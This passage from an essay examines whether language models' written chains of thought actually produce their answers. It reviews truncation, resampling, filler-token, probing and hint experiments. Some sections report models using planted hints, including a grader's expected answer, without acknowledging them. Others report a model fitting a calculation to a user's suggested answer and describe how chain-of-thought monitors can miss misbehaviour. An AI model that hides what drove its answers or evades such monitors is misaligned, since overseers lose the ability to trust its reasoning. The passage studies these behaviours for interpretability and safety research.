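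Unfamiliar problems would test the compressed-search explanation more directly. Cruz suggests positions that were absent from the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. But Leela's network receives only the board, so its input wouldn't show that knights can no longer move backwards, for example. Even a real search program would fail if nobody updated its rules. A fairer test would edit the knight heads to ignore backward moves and check whether the network's choices adapt across many positions.

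Researchers could test a language model for lookahead by inventing a small game, giving the rules in the prompt, and asking for a move with no written reasoning. They would choose positions where the obvious move loses two turns later. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have understood the rules well enough to use them in one pass. But if the model consistently found the winning move, and altering its representation of the later loss made it choose the obvious move instead, stored results from earlier searches would be a poor explanation.

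## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A language model's written reasoning might come before its answer without influencing it, just as a manager who has privately chosen a candidate can list the strengths of everyone on the shortlist before announcing the choice. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished reasoning that computes an answer from reasoning that rationalizes an answer the model has already computed internally. A model can deliberate in its chain of thought only if the text helps to compute the answer.

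Researchers test whether the written reasoning produces the answer by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Activation patching uses the same logic but alters hidden states instead of words.

### The 2023 tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports four such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model had to work out what percentage of Huhulians, an imaginary people, own at least four TVs, given that 30% own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and correctly chose 7.2%.

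In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences probably didn't produce it. In the error test, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken one and let the model continue. The model evidently used the altered text when they changed 24% to 20%, because it calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and then picked 4.67%.

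| Questions | Effect of truncation | Effect of errors | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Each effect is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the chain. The model's answers depended on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning influenced the answers but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

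The other two tests looked for benefits that don't come from the meaning of the text. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the exact wording. Replacing the sentences with rows of dots brought no improvement, which suggests that the model needed more than extra tokens to compute with. For this model, the benefit seems to have come from what the sentences meant. However, its chains averaged only four sentences, and today's reasoning models can write hundreds.

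### Resampling one sentence

Truncation can miss the importance of an early sentence in a long chain. If a model decides on a good method in sentence 13 but finishes the calculation in sentence 40, it will still answer wrongly when someone interrupts it at sentence 14. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again just before it. They then compared the final answers, using only new attempts in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning:

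importance = Σ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of final answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is its probability with a replacement. Suppose 80% of runs with the original sentence give the answer 19 and 20% give 20, but with a replacement 30% give 19 and 70% give 20. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be zero if replacing the sentence left the probabilities unchanged.

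Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The average chain had 144 sentences.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The chance of a correct final answer fell through sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model set out to convert the number to decimal. It calculated that the number was 419,430 and needed 19 binary digits, identified the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic, and explained that leading zeros don't count.

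When the researchers forced immediate answers, calculations seemed to be the most important sentences. When they used resampling instead, the most important sentences seemed to be those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Once the reasoning includes a plan to convert to decimal, the model nearly always does the same arithmetic, so removing one line of it makes little difference to the answer.

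This chain looks like deliberation because it contains two rival answers, a comparison and a return to the earlier answer, as criteria 2 and 6 require. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the network's attention to single sentences and measured the effect on later ones. The sentence that introduced the recheck of the answer 20 strongly affected the one that stated the conflict, which in turn affected the return to the problem near the end. These links suggest that the model used its earlier text to make the comparison. However, blocking attention puts the network in an unfamiliar state, and the detailed analysis covers only one problem.

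Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's effect on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that models often regenerate a deleted idea, so one removed from sentence 13 may return in sentence 20. The answer then stays the same even though it depends on the idea. Comparing only continuations in which the idea never reappears avoids this problem.

### Recovering from an inserted error

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the error test with reasoning models on a much larger scale. They altered the chains of nine open-weight models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through. The seven alterations included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. Each model then continued eight times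 from each of its own altered chains, and the researchers counted it as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

The models nearly always recovered. Alterations near the beginning of the reasoning did more harm, and the smallest model recovered least often. In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number for which putting a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times the number. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

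A model that answers correctly after an error is inserted into its reasoning may have ignored the text because it could find the answer without it, in which case the reasoning is a rationalization. Or it may have read the text carefully enough to find the error, in which case it was using and checking the text. The study used only problems that all the models had already solved, so some may have been easy enough to answer without the written reasoning.

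The five-cup shell game shows how to separate these explanations. In the correct record, the ball's positions are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 2, 2 and 4. A researcher could change the fifth position from 5 to 1 and let the model continue. A model that relies on the record will apply the last three swaps to position 1 and answer 3. If it writes that the ball should be at 5 and continues from there, it has checked the record. If it answers 4 without comment, it may have ignored the record or corrected it silently. With a thousand swaps, tracking the ball without the record would be much harder, so a correct answer would be better evidence that the model had checked the record.

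The study contains some evidence that models check their reasoning. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a chain expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. A wrong step made the remaining reasoning between 9% and 32% longer in eight of nine models. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration also helped models recover, raising the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the alteration was the start of an unrelated chain, 10% of the way through a logic problem.

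Expressions of doubt can also be a habit of style. One model wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had supplied, then confirmed it was right. But when paraphrasing removed many expressions of doubt, the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of their later sentences. Their chains usually became much shorter, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. Paraphrasing had made almost no difference in 2023, perhaps because the four-sentence chains of the model tested then contained little doubt to remove.

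Recovery depended more on which model continued the chain than on the quality of the text so far. When the strongest model, QwQ-32B, took over an altered chain from the weakest, it recovered in 97% of cases. The weakest model recovered in 67% of cases when it continued QwQ's chains, only slightly more than the 65% when it continued its own. On these problems, a strong model could apparently work out most of what it needed from the question.

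### Dots instead of reasoning

A model that must write before it can answer may need the content of the text or just the extra token positions. Each token, even a full stop, adds a column of hidden states that the model can use when computing later tokens.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a task that a model can solve with dots in place of written reasoning. The model sees a list of numbers and has to decide whether it contains three whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in zero. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. A small four-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy on lists of twelve three-digit entries when a row of dots came before the answer. Without dots it scored 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as many rounds.

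Pfau and colleagues describe how the dots could help. At each dot, one layer adds a different pair of entries, and the next layer searches for a third entry that brings the total to zero. The final position then checks whether any of these searches succeeded. The network can process the dots in parallel because the computation at each dot doesn't depend on the result at another.

Filler dots cannot make the computation deeper because, unlike a written number such as "86", they carry no result back to the lower layers. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

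The model learned to use dots only when its training included written solutions that broke the task into independent pairs. It usually failed when steps in the written solutions depended on earlier results, and it also failed when trained only on dots.

Large models have since started to benefit from filler without special training, as Gemini 3 Pro did on multi-hop questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied this in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task used small systems of equations. For example, a problem gave ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asked for 3da − 79, which requires computing 102, 81 and 243 to reach the answer, 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

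Brauer and colleagues tested whether the filler dots affected the answer by copying the key-value cache at the dots from one question into another with the same arithmetic but different values. The answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the other question's answer. The model therefore used information stored at the dots, but it also used other information.

When DeepSeek wrote out its steps, each intermediate result appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. When it produced filler dots instead, the results appeared in successively deeper layers, in the same order as when it answered immediately but spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler resembles an ordinary single pass more than a written derivation. A model that improves with dots can therefore compare more in parallel, but it still cannot revise an answer repeatedly.

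Some of the benefit of filler may not come from computing on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points. The effect varied with the model, the task and the choice of filler, so lists of animal names might help where Fibonacci numbers did not. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still benefited when they prevented the filler positions from reading the question, so those positions can't have been working on it. They suggest that filler may sometimes help by changing how the network distributes its attention.

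### Training on the wrong reasoning

Other training experiments separate the benefit of written reasoning from its content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training text contained a record of A* search, a standard algorithm that explores cells in order of distance travelled plus estimated distance to the goal. The record lists every cell the algorithm considers, so a program can check each step.

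They then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but gave each maze the search record from a different one. The results for models trained on 500,000 mazes without loops were:

| Text before the path in training | Correct paths in similar mazes | Correct paths in cave-like maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct search record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Record from another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

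The models with mismatched records never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they found slightly more paths than the models with correct records. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent text helps more than correct text. *Position* (2025) similarly reports that pretrained Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect reasoning than after training on correct reasoning.

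The irrelevant record may work like a row of dots, giving the network extra positions for processing the real maze. Finding a path when the outcome of every move is certain suits this kind of parallel work. But these experiments don't show where the benefit comes from. Copying hidden states from the record positions of one maze into those of another, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots, would help test this explanation.

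The maze results show that an improvement from writing isn't enough to establish that a model reasons as the text describes. They don't show that models ignore written reasoning in general. Training on mismatched records likely teaches a model that the record is useless for finding the path, whereas reasoning in ordinary text is usually connected to its conclusion.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily strengthen the connection between the written reasoning and the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues took a model trained on correct search records for mazes with randomly placed walls, and trained it further with the same kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers that had a valid search record fell from 81% to 43%.

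The length of the text can mislead in the same way. Models trained on mazes without loops wrote longer records for similar mazes that required more search, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between record length and the amount of search required. In an unfamiliar kind of maze, the correlation was 0.02. These models seem to have met Criterion 5, which requires more steps on harder problems, only where they could imitate the lengths they had seen in training.

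### Harder tasks and stronger models

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with both the model and the task. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. They then asked models of various sizes to add between two and sixteen numbers. Models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning more often when they were larger and when there were fewer numbers to add.

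Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the necessity and the propensity to reason in text. A model may write out an easy sum because training has made this a habit, even though it could have answered immediately. Writing is necessary only when a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows. Emmons and colleagues argue that when models need the chain to complete a task, they struggle to evade a monitor, a program that reads the chain for signs of misbehaviour.

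Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning can leave out other things that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes cases in which monitors missed what they were looking for even though the model demonstrably needed its reasoning.

Reliance on the text can also change within a single chain. Bogdan and colleagues stopped analyzing each chain once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Anything the model wrote after that point was unlikely to change the answer, even if it kept checking its work for many more sentences.

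Whether written steps compute the answer or rationalize it can therefore depend on how strong the model is. A small model may need to write down every partial sum when adding sixteen numbers, while a larger one might add them in a single pass and write the same lines without needing them. The larger model would also need to write them down if the sum were long enough. The best place to look for deliberation in the text is on problems that a model can solve with written reasoning but not without it, provided that replacing the reasoning with dots doesn't help just as much.

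## What the written reasoning leaves out

A model might solve a physics problem step by step without mentioning that it tried the right formula first because the user had suggested it. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which written reasoning reports what determined the answer. Cutting or altering the written reasoning can't reveal an influence that it doesn't mention.

### Planting a hint

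Researchers can instead put a known influence into the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As the forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they compared models' answers to similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but the models never mentioned it in their reasoning.

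Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the method on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, chosen at random. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint:

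acknowledgment rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
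| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained very little of the difference.

Young took these kinds of hints from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which found much lower acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, and Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The Anthropic study also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

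The definition alone can change the measured rate considerably. Young also classified the same answers with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models for unclear cases. By that measure, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues for B on other grounds has mentioned the hint without indicating that it mattered. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing hints or models within one study than for estimating how honest a model's reasoning is.

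Reasoning models seem to mention hints more often than ordinary ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found this for several kinds of cue. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on the professor hint and Qwen 2.5 72B, a non-reasoning model, scored 43.9%. The same study found that many models also failed to mention hints when they kept their original answer, which is less serious because the hint may have had no effect.

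Users who read only the final response learn much less. A keyword search of Young's data found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Clues that need working out

If a hint states the answer, a model can easily use it without writing anything about it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling reasoning unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention a hint, because this assumes that a network's computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step story. A short text must leave out most of the network's billions of parallel operations. The omissions matter more if they include steps that the model could only have carried out in writing.

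METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, this time with a clue in the prompt. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a model that now got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

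The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One was an email exchange about a donkey who eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. According to the emails, adding 4 to the original length gives the target answer, so a model has to calculate 8 + 3 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15. For each clue, METR estimated the probability the model gave to the correct solution when it had to respond without written reasoning. If this was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

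METR used a strict definition of faithfulness, which required the model to say that it had used a clue, and a relaxed one, which required only that it show every major step in working out the clue. The models often failed the strict test, even on difficult clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

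A separate model that saw the problem and the reasoning, but not the prompt, also detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. The detection rate was about 99% even for clues that were easy to use without mentioning them. An answer without a sound derivation is suspicious whether or not the model says where it came from.

METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The test also covers calculations that the models of 2025 needed to write down, and newer models may be able to do some of these in a single pass. Still, the result explains much of the difference between the low rates in hint experiments and the usefulness of written reasoning on harder tasks.

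### Unfaithful reasoning without hints

Planted hints are artificial, but models can also give misleading reasons for answers to ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" A model should answer yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

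Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no both when asked whether the Ajay River in India is further south than Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and when asked the reverse. For the first question, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. For the second, it argued that "south of" had no useful meaning for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Someone who saw only one of the responses might not notice anything wrong.

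To separate such cases from random mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it got wrong more often was one where the correct answer went against this lean.

The test flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with limited thinking. It detects only an influence strong enough to produce contradictory answers, so the low rates for reasoning models don't mean that their reasoning is complete.

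Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls, and the answer could then genuinely follow from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think rationalization is more likely, partly because models sometimes changed a film's release date in exactly the way needed to keep the same answer. Using probes, they also found some information about the yes-or-no lean in the hidden states before the reasoning began.

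### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a probe can predict the final answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may simply justify a choice the network has already made. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such choices in five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. They took the hidden state x at the last token of the prompt and calculated a direction from the training examples:

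w = average x before "yes" answers − average x before "no" answers

For each new question, they measured how closely x pointed in this direction. The standard measure of such a probe is AUC, the chance that a random example ending in "yes" scores higher than a random one ending in "no", which is 0.5 for guessing. On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, every model's AUC was at least 0.988. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most, AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

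Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the direction w to the models' hidden states at every token of the reasoning. This often reversed the models' answers, and did so more often than adding random vectors of the same length. In one case, the altered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In others, the models stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The direction therefore influences the answer. But because the researchers kept adding it throughout the reasoning, this experiment doesn't show that the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

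Another experiment suggests that the answers were not fixed before the reasoning began. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly. The models had a strong initial tendency towards one answer, but text supporting the other could still change it.

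In larger reasoning models, how early a probe can predict the answer depends heavily on the question's difficulty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. They also interrupted the models to force an answer, and gave another model only the text and asked whether it indicated an answer yet. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the probes were already accurate near the beginning, long before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the probes started near chance and improved gradually.

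Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the text-only reader improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions and by only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. Its reasoning on MMLU was therefore often what they call performative, meaning that the model kept writing as if it were still working out an answer it already strongly favoured. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on GPQA-Diamond was still 0.227, so some of its reasoning there may have been performative too.

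Words such as "wait" at least partly reflected what was happening inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also changed a lot. They could not consistently match individual reversals in the text to changes in the probe's prediction, so an expression of doubt is better evidence that the model was uncertain at some point than that its internal state shifted at that exact word.

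The same pattern appears in mathematics. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut the chains of three models at different points and forced an answer. They scored the models as follows:

score = ∫ a(r) × [1 − g(r)] dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here r is the fraction of the chain that remains, a(r) is accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of correct answers that the visible text already contains. A high score means a model often answers correctly before writing the answer down. In English, the smallest model scored 0.38 on school problems and 0.03 on competition problems.

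A probe in the middle of a chain can also mislead because a hidden state has to help produce the next word. If the next word is "Paris", a probe that finds "Paris" may have found the next word rather than the model's final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two by probing just before a model names a wrong candidate that it later rejects. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, where chance was 23%. A probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, barely above its chance level of 19%. With a different task, model and probe, however, the final answer could be read much better than the next candidate, so neither explanation fits every case.

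In some tasks, a probe can read the answer from the hidden states only at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose an action or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision about as well as a method that used only the text, with scores between 0.64 and 0.68. The probe's score rose to 0.976 at the end. By then, the decision could have entered the hidden states from the finished text, so *Why2Speak* warns against using late probes as evidence of an earlier choice.

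### Two traced calculations

Tracing the network's internal steps gives more direct evidence about whether an explanation is accurate. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. One route estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to one near 60 to get about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together, the two routes gave 95.

When asked how it had got the answer to an addition problem, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but the tracing showed no such procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it.

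In a second case, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. It had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't calculate this cosine directly. The tracing shows that it used the 4 from the user's message and the 5 from the coming multiplication to write a cosine beginning with 0.8. The multiplication then appeared to confirm the user's answer. The actual cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which gives a product of about 3.8.

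Lindsey and colleagues checked this explanation by suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. But when the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, the model calculated the root of 64 correctly whatever answer the user suggested, and its written step matched what the tracing found.

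These cases show that written steps can match the computation or hide how it was done, even in the same model on similar problems. Like the other cases the researchers traced, they don't show how often either happens. The researchers also couldn't tell from the tracing why the model used the suggested answer.

### How people explain their choices

People also leave out influences and give plausible reasons instead. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

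Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by naming a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this description well. Claude described the method anyone would expect, and it was wrong for much the same reason as the shoppers.

Many of the shoppers presumably did deliberate, looking at several pairs and comparing them, even though something they didn't notice affected the result. An incomplete report is therefore weak evidence against deliberation in a language model too. The comparison is limited, though, because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons couldn't have affected the choice. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so it can be part of the process as well as a report on it.

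### Carrying the computation and reporting it

Whether text carries a computation is a separate question from whether it reports all the important influences. Lanham and colleagues noted in 2023 that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found some evidence that the two properties occur separately in practice. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning when their initial beliefs were strong, but unfaithful reasoning by itself was more likely when those beliefs were weak.

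The grid below gives an example of each combination. No experiment can check whether a text reports everything that mattered, so the columns cover only the influence the researchers tested.

| | The model reports the influence | The model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The text carries the computation | A model works out a difficult clue in writing and says that it used a clue (METR) | A model works out a difficult clue in writing but doesn't say that it used one (METR) |
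| The text doesn't carry the computation | A model adopts an answer stated in a hint and says so (Young) | A model chooses a cosine to fit the user's answer and presents it as a calculation (Lindsey and colleagues) |

The lower-left placement is the least certain. A model can read an answer from a hint without writing anything, but writing about the hint may still affect whether the model follows it. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 clearly belongs in the lower right, because Claude gave it after the answer.

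A model's text can do real reasoning and also be a trace of reasoning done elsewhere, though critics of chain of thought sometimes present these as alternatives. The upper right of the grid covers such cases. Suppose a model writes out the pasta calculation, reaches 15, and never mentions the emails. Its text carries out steps that the model couldn't complete without writing, but it is also a misleading record, because a reader can't tell from it why a donkey's lunch is relevant to the original problem. In the same way, a model could compare two plans in writing and choose between them based on that comparison, even if an unmentioned hint had made one plan look better from the start.

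## How training moves reasoning steps from text into the forward pass

Which steps a model has to write down depends on its training as well as its number of layers. Training can teach one network to do steps internally that another network of the same design can do only in writing. People change similarly when they practise a skill, and AI researchers built this kind of learning into software long before language models existed.

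### Practice and chunking

In his 1996 paper, Sloman gives a practical reason for moving a plan from the deliberative layer to the reactive layer. An animal can't carry out an old plan while making a new one if both use the same mechanism, but it can do both at once when the reactive layer carries out the old plan. He thinks many kinds of human learning work like this, including learning to sight-read music and becoming a fluent programmer.

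Sloman left open whether a plan changes form when it moves from the deliberative layer to the reactive one. The transfer might translate it into another form, as a compiler translates source code into processor instructions. Or the reactive layer might use the same structure, but faster and less flexibly.

Soar, a software architecture for building artificial agents, has a precise version of this process called chunking. Soar's knowledge of how to act consists of if-then rules that propose, evaluate or apply actions, and these rules all fire in parallel (*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, 2025). When the rules don't settle what to do, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a temporary workspace in which it can plan or search. If this produces a result, chunking combines the rules that led to it into one new rule. The next time a similar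 situation arises, the new rule bypasses both the impasse and the reasoning (*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022).

Suppose a Soar agent, like Minsky's Joan, is standing in the street with one rule for retreating and another for crossing. In the substate it predicts that crossing could injure it, so it retreats. Chunking might then produce the rule "if I am in the street and a car is near, retreat". The agent will now retreat immediately, without predicting anything. If its original reasoning never checked whether the car was moving, it will also retreat from a parked car.

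Soar can compress any number of rules into one and use the result immediately. ACT-R, another architecture, combines only two successive rules at a time and has to learn a new rule several times before using it. Researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to change it so that it also needed repetition.

### Deleting the written steps

In a language model, the training procedure has to do the chunking. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early method that trains one model to write out its steps and a second to predict the first model's hidden states from the question alone.

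Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced a simpler method called stepwise internalization:

1. Train the model to write all the steps and then the answer.
2. Delete the first few tokens of the steps from the training examples, and continue training on what is left.
3. Repeat until no steps remain and the model answers directly.

If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the written steps and y is the answer, training at each stage minimises

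−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

where s is the number of tokens deleted so far. In the main experiments, s rose by 8 with each pass through the training data. Once it reaches m, only the answer is left to predict.

This training fails easily. Each deletion suddenly changes the task, so Deng and colleagues deleted one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time to give the model practice at the next stage. They also reset the optimizer, the program that adjusts the network's parameters, after each deletion. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the training data instead of 8 made training fail on seven-digit multiplication. In another case, two runs differed only in their random seeds, and only one learned the task.

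Deleting steps from the beginning worked much better than deleting them from the end. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread the work of early steps across all the positions in the question. The last steps depend on earlier ones, and only a few positions remain between them and the answer.

### What has to replace the steps in 12 × 34

Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with 12 × 34. The written steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which sum to 408. The model writes every number backwards, so that it produces the units digit first, and its full response is "8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4". Training deletes one token at a time, first the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign, until only the answer "8 0 4" is left.

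Without 48 and 360 to read back, the network can work out each digit of the answer from the products of single digits:

| Digit of the answer | Products needed | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 and 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 |

The carry is the difficult part. When the model writes the hundreds digit, it can read the 0 it has just written, but that 0 could have come from a total of 0, 10 or 20. It has to recover the total of 10 from its hidden states or compute it again. In longer multiplications, a digit in the middle depends on many products and on carries from all the columns before it.

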